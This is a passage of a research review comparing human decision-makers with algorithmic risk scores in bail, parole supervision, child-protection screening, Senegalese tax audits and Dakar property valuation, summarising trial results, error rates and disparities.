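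Chance determined whether the judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation in a given case. Because a computer could work out the recommendation either way, the researchers could also measure how often a judge who had not seen it would have disagreed. An earlier version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the counts behind these figures:

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
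|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge chose release, PSA recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, PSA recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All cases in which the judge chose cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| All cases in which the PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |

Without the PSA, the judge's decisions differed from its recommendations in just over 30 per cent of cases. Seeing the PSA raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not make the decisions more accurate. For new crime, there was no significant change in the overall error rate or in the proportions of false positives and false negatives. The judge demanded cash bail from about a quarter of defendants with or without the PSA. The PSA therefore seems to have changed who had to pay rather than how many did, without clearly improving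 the choice.

Showing the PSA more selectively would not have helped much either. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the best rule was to show it only when the defendant had fairly high scores and a warning about violence. That rule would have prevented about one error in every 100 cases.

This lack of improvement roughly matches less rigorous evidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which introducing risk tools was associated with small reductions in jailing and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. They conclude that the tools have had modest effects at most.

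### Estimating how the PSA would do alone

Dane County never set bail by the PSA alone, so the researchers could only put upper and lower bounds on how well that would have worked. In the group where the judge did not see the PSA, she released 195 people for whom it recommended cash bail, and the researchers know what those people did afterwards. She also required cash bail from 89 people for whom it recommended release, so there is no record of how they would have behaved under a signature bond.

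Suppose 49 of the 195 committed a new crime, which would be close to the trial's overall rate of 25 per cent. The judge then made 49 false negatives, and the PSA would have made 146 false positives. The best case for the PSA is that none of the other 89 would have offended, which adds 89 false positives to the judge's total. With L again standing for the harm of one false positive, the two sets of errors cost:

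judge = 49 + 89L

PSA = 146L

The judge's errors do less harm than the PSA's whenever L is greater than 49/57, or about 0.86, even on the assumption most favourable to the PSA. Below that value, which errors do less harm depends on how the 89 would have behaved.

The real threshold for new crime is higher, at 1.78, partly because Ben-Michael and colleagues also required strong evidence that the difference was not due to chance. Someone who thinks a needless demand for cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime should prefer the judge. Many people would put the ratio lower, and for them the trial does not show which is better. The researchers tried values of L from 0.01 to 100 and never found enough evidence to prefer the PSA. Their clearest finding is that using the PSA alone would have led to more needless demands for cash bail than the judge made. The difference in false negatives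 was generally too uncertain to show which would produce fewer.

They then gave the PSA's inputs to Llama3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It also chose unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, both overall and in every subgroup. Newer models are much more capable than Llama3 and might do better. But a model given only a defendant's age and criminal history has little more to go on than the PSA does. In the mid-Atlantic city, a machine-learning model with the same inputs as the points system lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that complex methods gain little here because the data are a few simple facts with few hidden patterns.

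### Why the results differ

Angelova and colleagues found that most judges who saw the score did worse than the algorithm alone, and the Dane County trial found that seeing a score did not improve decisions. These findings are compatible, because judges may fail to benefit from a score whether the algorithm does better or worse than they do. The studies do conflict over the algorithm alone, which would have beaten most judges in the mid-Atlantic city but apparently not in Dane County.

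Much of that conflict may come from the thresholds. Angelova and colleagues compared judges and algorithm at equal release rates. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the PSA's actual recommendations, which called for cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, compared with the judge's 25 per cent. The PSA's extra false positives may therefore reflect a low threshold rather than poor ranking of defendants by risk. The published results don't show whether the PSA would have beaten the judge if the county had raised the threshold to match the judge's rate. They are good evidence against following the PSA's existing recommendations automatically, but weaker evidence that the judge was better at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

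The tools may also differ in quality. The mid-Atlantic city had tested its own tool on local defendants, whereas the PSA is a general tool that many places use. Researchers often measure such tools by the chance that a randomly chosen person who later offends or misses court has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six bail tools, including the PSA, in which results ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. A judge could more easily beat a tool near the bottom of that range, so a result for one tool may not hold for another.

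Differences between judges could matter just as much. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the same judge deciding with and without the PSA, and they do not give separate results for individual judges. About one in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city beat the algorithm, and a county where a few people make most of the bail decisions might have such a judge. Working conditions could also matter. Judges who decide from a written report before a five-minute video hearing have little chance to learn anything that would justify an override. A judge who hears more from the defendant and the lawyers has more information, though neither study tested whether that helps.

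The Dane County results are also provisional. They cover about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method rather than a final analysis. Adding the remaining cases will reduce random error, but the bounds will stay wide as long as the judge's decisions differ from the PSA's recommendations for many people whose behaviour under a signature bond nobody can observe.

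The choice of outcome probably explains less. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. In Dane County, the PSA alone made more errors than the judge on both missed court dates and violent crime, if both kinds of error count equally. But the two studies measured slightly different decisions. Angelova and colleagues recorded whether a defendant actually went free, while Ben-Michael and colleagues recorded whether the judge demanded cash, and some defendants paid and went free.

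A court deciding whether to let its judges override its tool would have to compare each judge with the tool at the same release rate, as Angelova and colleagues did, because it can't tell from either study what is right for its own judges and tool. If a few judges consistently do better than the tool, banning all overrides would lose the benefit of their judgement.

### Overrides in parole supervision

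Parole officers in Georgia also override risk scores, but they decide how closely to supervise people who have left prison. The score runs from 1 to 10, and the recommended supervision is standard up to 5, high from 6 to 8 and specialised for 9 and 10. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, examined 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to one of the cut-offs. Officers chose closer supervision than the score recommended for 1,254 of them and lighter supervision for 941.

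Across the sample, 61 per cent of people were arrested again within three years. The rate was 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower after a harsh override than when officers followed the score, depending on which other differences the researchers adjusted for. The rate after a lenient override was not significantly different from the rate when they followed the score.

The closer supervision that follows a harsh override could itself explain the fall in arrests, which Assamidanov and Powell take as a sign that officers noticed risks the score had missed. If closer supervision reduces arrests for everyone, officers could have achieved the same fall by picking parolees at random. Bail judges' release conditions raise the same difficulty, but the problem is worse for parole overrides because they consist entirely of a change in supervision.

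Officers also chose whom to override. Assamidanov and Powell argue that this strengthens their finding, because officers imposed closer supervision on people with more violent histories, who should have been more likely to reoffend. But those people were also about a year older on average and had fewer arrests for drugs and property crime, which usually predict fewer new arrests. The researchers could adjust for recorded differences, but not for what only the officer knew. Powell also worked for the agency whose officers they were assessing.

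Lenient overrides could be useful even if officers have no special skill at prediction. Officers used them to move 941 people to lighter supervision, which freed staff time for other cases, with no detectable rise in arrests. The estimates cannot rule out a rise of up to about four percentage points, so the agency would need to decide whether the time saved is worth that risk.

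## Adding information the score lacks: evidence from child protection

Staff who screen reports of child abuse are better placed than the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city to know something an algorithm has missed, because the scores they use mostly summarise a family's past, while the staff also know what somebody has just reported.

### From the call to the decision

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) examines how one of Colorado's largest counties handles calls to its child-protection hotline. When a teacher, doctor or neighbour rings, a hotline worker writes down the allegation. Unless the report is an emergency, it usually goes to a team of about six social workers on the next weekday morning. One member reads out the allegation, others look up earlier reports and criminal records, and another takes notes. The team discusses the family until everyone agrees on whether to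 investigate.

If they decide to investigate, an investigator visits the home, and the family may get services or, in extreme cases, lose the child to foster care. If they decide not to, the family often never learns that anybody reported them. The county investigates about 30 per cent of reports and could not visit every family. A false negative leaves a child in danger, and a false positive puts a family through an unnecessary visit that is intrusive and sometimes traumatic.

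The county's algorithm gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that the agency will remove the child from home within two years. The chance is below 0.5 per cent at a score of 1, 14 per cent at 15 and 48 per cent at 20. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan at the Centre for Social Data Analytics built the algorithm, a fairly simple statistical model rather than a language model, from about 500,000 past records. It rates 0.76 on the 0.5-to-1 scale used for bail tools, slightly above their range.

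Most of the model's predictive power comes from the family's earlier contact with child protection, which staff could look up. The model does not use the new allegation, because the text of the call is never sent to the state computers that run it. A team in this office that hears about a child with fresh burns therefore has important information that the score cannot reflect.

### The Colorado trial

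For 17 months from November 2020, a computer randomly determined whether the teams could see a family's scores. Families who were reported again kept their original assignment. The trial covered 4,681 children. The teams did not have to open the tool, but they recorded a score for at least 73 per cent of the children whose scores they could see.

Grimon and Mills measured harm from hospital records across the whole state. This avoids much of the selective labels problem, since hospitals treat injured children whether or not the agency has investigated. They counted six kinds of visit that earlier research had linked to abuse or neglect:

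| Type of hospital visit | Average per child, score hidden | Change when teams could see the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |

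The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. None of the six results meets that standard on its own, but all are in the same direction. When they are combined into one index, harm falls by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. For comparison, children whom the agency placed in foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children. The paper's abstract reports a 29 per cent fall in injuries, but its main results and conclusion report 21 per cent.

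Showing teams the scores had its largest effect on the worst cases. About 0.6 per cent of children whose scores the teams could see were in the top one per cent for harm across the whole trial, compared with about 1.5 per cent of those whose scores were hidden, a difference of about 20 children.

There are reasons for caution. Grimon and Mills chose the six outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them into an index or the test of extreme cases. Counting each visit once instead of using the index gives a fall of 13 per cent, with a p-value of 0.100. The software also made mistakes in the random assignment, so the researchers dropped 238 children. Another 80 moved from hidden to visible scores during the trial. Under a deliberately pessimistic assumption about those 80, the p-value for the index rises to 0.10.

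Two other checks support the result. For 11 per cent of the children in the group with visible scores, the teams tried to open the score and could not, and those children fared no better than the group with hidden scores. Total hospital visits did not change, so families do not seem to have been avoiding doctors. The trial is good evidence of augmentation, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

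### How the teams chose better

Teams investigated about the same share of children when they had the score as when they did not. Any benefit therefore had to come mainly from choosing different children to investigate, and the researchers looked for it among the children nobody investigated.

Imagine two groups of 1,000 children, assigned at random by a computer so that in each group 100 children will end up in hospital unless the agency steps in. Teams investigate 300 children in each group. In the first group, the teams work without the score and reach 40 of the 100, which leaves 60 among the 700 children they do not visit. In the second, the teams have the score and reach 50, which leaves 50. Because the agency helped neither set of 700, the lower number in the second must mean that the teams with the score left safer children unvisited.

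In the trial, harm among uninvestigated children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Some of these families received voluntary services, which could also have affected harm, but the amount of such help did not measurably change when teams had the score.

Investigators' findings support the same conclusion. They found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6 per cent when it had not. The investigators could not see the score, so it probably did not prompt them to look harder. Among children scoring 16 or more, the teams with the tool also picked out those with more hospital visits in the previous six months, although the teams could not see medical records.

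Yet the share of children the teams investigated barely rose with the score, whether or not they could see it. One reason is the law. A child with no history must get an investigation if the caller describes sexual abuse, while a child with a score of 20 should not get one if the caller describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect. Another reason is that the agency often knows high-scoring families already. In the previous year it had investigated 30 per cent of the children with the highest score, and another visit might have added little.

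The score seems to have changed what the teams talked about. Grimon and Mills searched the teams' discussion notes for certain words. With the score available, the share of children's cases in which the notes mentioned siblings or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points from 59 per cent. The share with words about timing, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose by 4.3 points from 65 per cent. The tool listed every child in the household and condensed the family's history into a number, which may have left the teams more time to ask what had changed since the last report and who was looking after the children now.

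The benefits were also concentrated in difficult cases. Harm fell among children whose notes contained question marks or words like "unclear", those whose cases took at least 15 minutes to discuss, and those with a recent hospital visit. The tool had almost no effect in the remaining cases. This pattern fits the idea that the tool saved teams some searching, but does not prove it. The changes in the notes were small, and a program used to predict from the notes whether a team had the tool did only a little better than chance. Perhaps people would have thought about the family's history after seeing any number on the screen.

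### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

Augmentation does not establish whether the teams with the tool achieved synergy. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because the law requires some investigations and rules out others regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead made two estimates.

For the first, they took the children whose scores the teams could not see and imagined investigating the 30 per cent with the highest scores. Where the teams had made the same choice, the outcome is already known. Where a team had investigated and the algorithm would not, they assumed that the child would have been just as well off without the visit, which favours the algorithm. That leaves the children whom only the algorithm would have investigated. For each of them:

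harm under the algorithm = the larger of y − R and H₀

Here y is the harm that the hospital records show, R is the assumed benefit of an investigation, and H₀ is the index value of a child with none of the six kinds of visit. The researchers tried a range of values for R. Whenever R was below one standard deviation, average harm was lower with the teams and the tool together than with the algorithm alone. A benefit of one standard deviation would be very large, about twice the gap in harm between children in foster care and other children. The estimate favours synergy, but the difference between the two approaches could easily be due to chance.

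The second estimate tests whether the teams should have followed the score more often, for example by investigating every child who scored 20. When teams could not see the scores, the children with a 20 whom they did not investigate went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. A compulsory investigation might have helped many of them. When teams could see the scores, the figure was only 0.1, so there was much less to gain from a compulsory rule. The comparison rests on few children, and its p-value is 0.070. It also supports a weaker conclusion than the first estimate, because finding no significant benefit from relying more on the score does not show that people outperform it.

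The algorithm was a weak benchmark in both exercises because it ranked children without information about why anybody had called. A language model could process the call notes, which would remove part of the staff's advantage, but the trial did not test one. Grimon and Mills argue that leaving the allegation out of the algorithm may have helped, because the staff knew exactly what they had to contribute. They suggest that the group discussions and the staff's part in designing the tool may also have helped. Every team worked under these conditions, so the trial cannot show which of them mattered.

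People had a clearer effect on which families the agency investigated. According to the same simulation, the algorithm alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without the tool did, but it would not have reduced harm to those children any more than teams with the tool did.

The estimates for Black children are much less certain, because the trial included only 170 of them. Without the score, teams investigated Black children with below-average risk at a rate about 43 percentage points higher than other children at that level. Showing the score cut this gap by about 40 points. But some of the groups behind these figures had barely more than 20 children. When the researchers added hospital records to identify race, the estimated reduction fell to 22 points and could have been due to chance. The result of the analysis they had registered before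 the trial was not statistically significant either.

### Results from other counties

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a randomised evaluation of similar size, with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors there decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. When they received a score alongside the usual records, foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, with no sign that racial disparities widened.

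In Northampton, unlike in Colorado, help shifted towards cases with high scores. This may be because the decisions were different. A hotline team has to judge whether one allegation justifies a visit, whereas a family's history may be more useful for deciding how closely to watch a case. The fall in later reports also differs from Colorado's, which was 5 per cent and not statistically significant. Reports are an imperfect measure of harm, since they depend on who sees the child. Part of Northampton's fall could reflect the extra foster placements, because children who have left home no longer live with the people whom callers reported.

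Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 recorded meetings in Douglas County, also in Colorado. The meetings covered 207 reports, some with a score and some without. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on old events or lacked information about the circumstances. They were not hostile to the tool, but the researchers found only two cases in which a high score led staff to change their decision.

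Two changed decisions seem too few to produce the benefits that Grimon and Mills found. But a transcript shows a change only if staff state one view and then switch to another, so it would miss cases where the score steered the discussion before anyone had taken a position. The recordings also date from soon after the tool was introduced. Still, Eiermann and colleagues describe the effects in the wider Douglas County trial as modest, which suggests that a similar tool in the same state can achieve much less. Because that trial assigned the tool by team and day, a family could have a hidden score at the first report and a visible one at the next, which may have masked part of the effect.

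The effects were also small in a large western county whose computer system could display scores at morning meetings but not in the afternoon. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares how morning and afternoon decisions changed, using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each covering one person in one report. With the score, teams investigated fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the remaining families to a gentler assessment instead of a full investigation. Decisions about higher-risk reports did not change.

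Most of the effect came in the first months and then faded. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that office routines and staff discretion limited the tool's influence. Staff may have lost interest in the score, or they may have learned from it and begun to treat afternoon reports the same way. An agency that judged the tool on its first months could expect too much from it.

### Wrong scores and default decisions in Allegheny County

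Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the first automated tool of this kind in August 2016. It too predicts removal from home on a scale from 1 to 20. Individual call screeners use it, and a supervisor reviews their recommendations.

At one point a technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how screeners responded. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) summarises the result: screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. Their decisions had moved closer to the scores after the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it in general. They could notice mistakes because they knew the allegation and could open the records from which the tool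 calculates its score. Some wrong scores still went unchallenged, so people can catch some of the errors caused by a software fault, but an agency cannot count on them to catch every error.

Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone, and interviewed staff about how they used the scores to address racial disparities. Haim and Vaithianathan cite the study as evidence that staff may deliberately soften an algorithm's recommendations. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never intended the tool to work without people. The objection is fair about the county's practice, but it matters less to an agency considering automation, because such an agency needs that comparison.

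Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared screeners' decisions before and after they had the tool. Using 79,725 referrals that mainly alleged neglect, they found that screeners had been investigating reports about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among reports with scores of 18 to 20, it reduced the gap by 6 points, or about two thirds. The overall gap grew again in later years, but the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted.

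The system usually marked reports with these high scores for investigation by default. It did so when the score was above 17 and a child in the case was 16 or under, and a screener then needed a supervisor's approval to override the default. The racial gap therefore shrank most where the county had made overrides harder. In the Colorado trial, by contrast, teams were free to ignore the score, and the apparent reduction in the gap was among low-risk children.

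Both kinds of error also became less common in Allegheny. The share of reports in which screeners left a family alone but the agency removed a child within six months fell from 1.50 to 1.17 per cent for white children and from 3.02 to 2.70 per cent for Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18 per cent for both groups. But the study compares earlier and later years, so other changes in the county may have contributed, and both measures depend on the agency's own decisions rather than on independent evidence of harm. Vaithianathan, whose team builds these tools, co-wrote both this study and the one in the western county.

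### What past removals encode

These studies describe the prediction target of three tools, those in the Colorado trial, Douglas County and Allegheny. All three predict whether the agency will take a child from home. Removal differs from abuse because it is a decision by officials and courts, and it reflects whom they suspected and how they judged the home as well as how much danger the child was in.

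Suppose officials in the past removed 20 of every 100 Black children and 10 of every 100 white children who faced the same danger. A model trained to predict removals will give the Black children higher risk scores, and it will look more accurate the more closely it reproduces the old pattern. Leaving race out of the data, as Allegheny does, only partly solves this, because the model can pick up much of the same pattern from earlier reports, jail records and contact with other county services.

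Those records are also biased, because a family under close watch collects more reports than an equally troubled family that nobody is watching. If a high score leads to another investigation, that creates another record, which can raise the score the next time somebody reports the family. Critics such as Virginia Eubanks and Emily Keddell see the tools as part of a growing surveillance of families, or as an attempt to fix deeper problems with technology. Parents also have little chance to contest a score. In the Colorado county, an agreement between the agency and the developers keeps secret which facts the final model uses, and even the staff get no explanation of why a particular score is high.

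Evidence from Grimon and Mills partly supports the developers. They checked the score against hospital records that the developers had never seen and found that children with higher scores later suffered more harm, across the racial, ethnic and income groups they examined. The score therefore contains information about danger and does not merely repeat the agency's habits. But a score can predict harm within every group and still be too high for one of them. In the simulation, relying on the algorithm alone led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children with no extra reduction in harm, as the critics would have expected.

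Their case against automation is stronger than their case against using a score as advice, where results vary from place to place. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a study of several counties in one state by Parker and colleagues (2022), in which tools led to more intervention in poorer families in some counties and smaller disparities in others. They also cite a 2024 study of 121 counties by Eiermann, which found narrower racial gaps but no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments, and possibly more intervention in poor families. In both studies, staff used the tools after an investigation had begun, so the findings may not apply to hotline screening.

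Hospital records also leave out the harm that an investigation can do to a family. With the score, the Colorado teams made better choices about which families to investigate, but they carried out about as many investigations as without it. The trial's results therefore would not satisfy someone who thinks the agency investigates too many families.

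## When officials know more than the data, and when they know less: tax and inspection

The hotline teams in Colorado had an advantage over their algorithm because they knew what the caller had just reported. Officials in other jobs may know less than the data show. In one experiment in Senegal's tax administration, inspectors were better than a risk score at choosing which firms to audit. In another, officials were far worse than a formula at estimating the rental value of property. Bassirou Sarr, of Senegal's finance ministry, co-wrote both studies.

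### Choosing which firms to audit

A tax audit checks whether a firm owes more than it declared. Senegal can't audit every firm, and its inspectors have traditionally had wide freedom to choose which ones to audit. *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, 2018) describes this freedom as a trade-off. Inspectors can use what they have heard or noticed about a firm, but they may also misjudge it, favour it or take a bribe to leave it alone. Checking a firm's returns against other records by hand takes a lot of effort, so a computer seemed likely to help.

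Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, tested this on the country's annual audit programme. Inspectors chose half of the firms and an algorithm chose the other half. The trial's registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (AEA RCT Registry), sets out the procedure and gives dates from March 2018 to December 2019. Inspectors first proposed their firms without knowing about the algorithm. The researchers then ranked firms by risk score and took the same number from the top of the list.

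The algorithm was a transparent formula rather than a trained model. It gave firms higher scores for inconsistencies in their returns, including conflicts with third-party information (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, *How to target enforcement at scale?*, 2022). For example, a trader might declare sales of 50 million francs in a year when customs recorded 80 million francs of imports in its name. *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) lists data sources including tax returns, customs records, treasury payments and the purchases that firms report for value added tax.

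The audits chosen by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to be carried out than those inspectors had chosen, and they detected 47 per cent less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption, perhaps because an inspector who has not chosen a firm can still bargain with it once the audit begins.

The researchers have revised the size of the gap more than once. In a 2024 seminar abstract, Brockmeyer reported that the two methods detected similar amounts of evasion and that the algorithm's audits were faster. In September 2025, Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall at 89 per cent. The World Bank has since replaced that figure with 47 per cent under the same paper number. The January 2026 data package also gives 47 per cent, so this is the latest estimate. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reproduced all the paper's main tables and figures in a World Bank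 verification report, also titled *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*. Their check confirms that the code produces the published numbers, but it does not show that the researchers analysed the data in the best way. We can be fairly confident that the algorithm did not beat the inspectors, but much less confident about the size of the inspectors' advantage.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from choosing better firms. The evasion that a list of firms brings to light depends on two things:

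evasion found per firm listed = share of audits carried out × average evasion found in each

If inspectors carry out 70 of every 100 audits they chose themselves and 53 of every 100 that the algorithm chose, the algorithm's list will produce 24 per cent less than theirs, even if each completed audit finds the same amount. The International Growth Centre (IGC), a research organisation, calls implementation the main bottleneck in the Senegalese experiment, but adds that the inspectors' audits also uncovered larger amounts.

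Inspectors may have dropped the algorithm's cases for good reasons, such as knowing that a firm had closed. They may also have put more effort into cases they chose themselves. Differences in the firms' recorded characteristics did not explain the lower rate of completion, according to Brockmeyer's abstract. General hostility to computers also seems an unlikely explanation, since 80 per cent of Senegal's tax inspectors told the researchers that they favoured data-driven selection. The inspectors also tended to choose larger firms, which have more tax to hide. That is a sensible way to raise money, but it takes less insight than spotting a cheat among similar firms.

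### Why machine learning would have helped only a little

A hand-built formula may be a weak test of what algorithms can do, so Bachas and colleagues also estimated how a machine-learning model would have performed. They concluded that it would have raised detected evasion only moderately, citing the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data.

The limits of the data are clearest for firms that buy and sell for cash. If neither side reports a transaction, there are no conflicting records for a model to find. Machine learning can make better use of recorded clues, but it can't add information that was never recorded. An inspector may have this information, for example from walking past a busy shop that declares almost no sales.

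Selective labels are a problem here too, because the model can learn only from firms that inspectors have audited. If inspectors have mostly audited large importers, any model, however powerful, will have little data on small builders and will have to extrapolate to rank them.

Better records may change the result. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used tax returns and audits for all sole proprietors in Italy to estimate that replacing the least promising 10 per cent of audits with the same number chosen by an algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38 per cent. But no Italian office carried out the replacement audits for the study. The estimate assumes that they would be completed, which was part of the difficulty in Senegal, so it may be too optimistic.

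### Putting a value on property in Dakar

Senegal taxes property on the annual rent it earns or could earn. In the capital, Dakar, most rental agreements are informal and owners rarely report sales, so the administration has to estimate that rent. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, tested ways to estimate it during the country's first digital property tax census, which ran mainly from June 2021 to April 2023. They randomly assigned 94 neighbourhoods with about 41,600 properties to two groups.

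In 47 neighbourhoods, officials visited each property, asked the occupants about rent and used their own judgement if nobody answered or the answer seemed unrealistic. In the other 47, officials entered 18 features visible from the street, such as the type of cladding and the state of the fence. A formula combined these with the property's location and its size as measured from satellite images. The officials did not see the resulting value and could not change it. The researchers also applied a second formula to these neighbourhoods, without the officials' 18 entries. Both formulas had this form:

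log(annual rental value) = a + b × log(built area) + c × floors + d × neighbourhood (+ e × visible features)

Built area is the ground area multiplied by the number of floors, and the letters stand for weights that a computer estimated. The second formula leaves out the term in brackets. That formula still used floor counts that professional assessors had recorded on site, because the administration had not yet processed the satellite images that would show building height. A version without height gave the same main results.

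The researchers took the weights from valuations of 4,916 properties by licensed real estate assessors, who cost ten times as much per day as the census officials. They compared all three methods with the assessors' values for 2,289 properties. Because the assessors had valued every one of these properties, the comparison avoided the selective labels problem. The median property had a rental value of 5.6 million francs a year, or about $10,000.

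| | Officials' judgement | Formula with officials' entries | Formula without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, million francs | about 8.5 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Average spread of tax rates, as a share of the median rate | 143% | 60% | 46% |
| Median tax rate, cheapest fifth (4.4% by law) | 3.8% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Median tax rate, most expensive fifth (8.6% by law) | 1.7% | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Share of all tax owed by the top tenth of properties | 49.9% | 63.3% | 66.9% |

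The formula cut the average error by 45 per cent with the officials' entries and by 56 per cent without them. When officials used their own judgement, owners of similar properties could face very different bills. Differences between officials explained 34 per cent of the variation in errors, compared with 9 per cent when officials only entered features. Officials also valued the most expensive properties at a median of 23 per cent of their market value, so the richest owners faced the lowest tax rates.

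When assessors recorded the visible features, the formula that used them was slightly more accurate than the formula without them. But officials entered many of the features wrongly, particularly the type of cladding, which has six categories that are hard to tell apart. The formula's average error was 1.9 million francs larger with the officials' entries than with the assessors'. An agency that wants human input in a formula therefore needs to test the formula with entries from the staff who will collect that input.

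One objection is that Knebelmann and colleagues used the assessors' values both to build the formulas and to judge them. They got almost the same results when they tested the formulas only on properties they had not used to build them. But this test could not detect consistent errors by the assessors, and only one assessor saw each property. When the researchers rebuilt the formulas from the rents and values residents reported in surveys, the formulas still seemed more accurate than the officials, but only the difference in median error was statistically significant. The assessors' figures did correspond fairly closely to reported rents, with a correlation of 0.74 among fully rented properties.

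### Ignorance or bribery

Officials undervalued expensive property about as much in a test, where nobody could gain from a low answer, as they did in the field. The researchers wanted to know whether bribery explained the low values, since owners of expensive houses have the most to gain from a bribe. They showed officials photographs of one cheap and one expensive property and asked them to estimate the rent. On average, the officials valued the expensive one at 31 per cent of its true value.

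Bribery is a poor explanation for the overall pattern of low valuations, though some officials may have taken money. If bribes were the cause, valuations should have been lowest where an official had met the owner. In the most expensive fifth of properties, the median valuation was higher when the two had met (31 per cent of market value) than when they had not (20 per cent), although the difference was not significant. Only 1 per cent of owners said anyone had asked them for a bribe, and the officials had no part in collecting the tax.

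The officials' limited knowledge of property values is a better explanation. They were temporary employees with four days of training, and those who rented their own homes paid rents in the bottom 5 per cent of market values. They also gave too little weight to size. When built area doubled and other recorded features stayed the same, the assessors' values rose by about 43 per cent and the officials' by about 28 per cent. A fact sheet on Dakar's property values did not make the officials more accurate in the photograph test, and they did not improve as they covered more properties. Adding their valuations to the formula barely improved it.

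The officials did have some useful local knowledge about cheap properties. In the cheapest fifth, their median valuation was 83 per cent of market value, while both formulas overvalued these properties by more than 20 per cent. The gap in accuracy between the officials and the formula was also smaller for cheap properties whose owners the officials had met. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that a government that wants to avoid overtaxing poor owners could use officials' valuations for the cheapest fifth and the formula that excludes officials' entries for the rest. This would be somewhat less accurate, because the formulas had smaller errors on average even among cheap properties. The formula would also have to identify the cheapest fifth, and it would miss 17 per cent of them.

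Taxpayers did not seem to mind which method the government used. In a survey of about 4,000 owners, half preferred the algorithm for the region as a whole and 44.5 per cent preferred it for their own property. When interviewers described an imaginary tax bill, halving the amount made people 10.2 percentage points more willing to pay. Attributing the bill to an algorithm instead of an official made a difference of 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. After interviewers explained that the algorithm gives similar properties similar bills more often, the difference rose to 2.9 points, which was only weakly significant.

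These answers concern the method at a given price, but the formula raises many people's bills. Owners of the most expensive properties liked the algorithm best. They stood to lose most from it, but nobody had told them this. Visits, complaints and appeals were slightly more common in neighbourhoods that used the algorithm, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared bills of the same size.

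### What differs between the two tasks

Location and built area account for most of the variation in Dakar's property values, and a satellite can record both for every building, so the property formula started with nearly complete data. The audit score had to rely on what firms had failed to hide, because a firm that evades tax tries to keep the relevant facts out of the records.

The property researchers could also pay assessors for good measurements of what they wanted to predict, but measuring how much tax a firm has evaded requires an audit. Knebelmann and colleagues say that this prevented the audit researchers from fitting their score to known evasion, so they followed international practice instead. Even when a model can be trained, its predictions may not help officials act. IGC describes work in an Indian state where machine learning accurately identified firms that existed only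 on paper, but this did not necessarily lead to more enforcement, because what the models predicted did not match what officials could prove in law.

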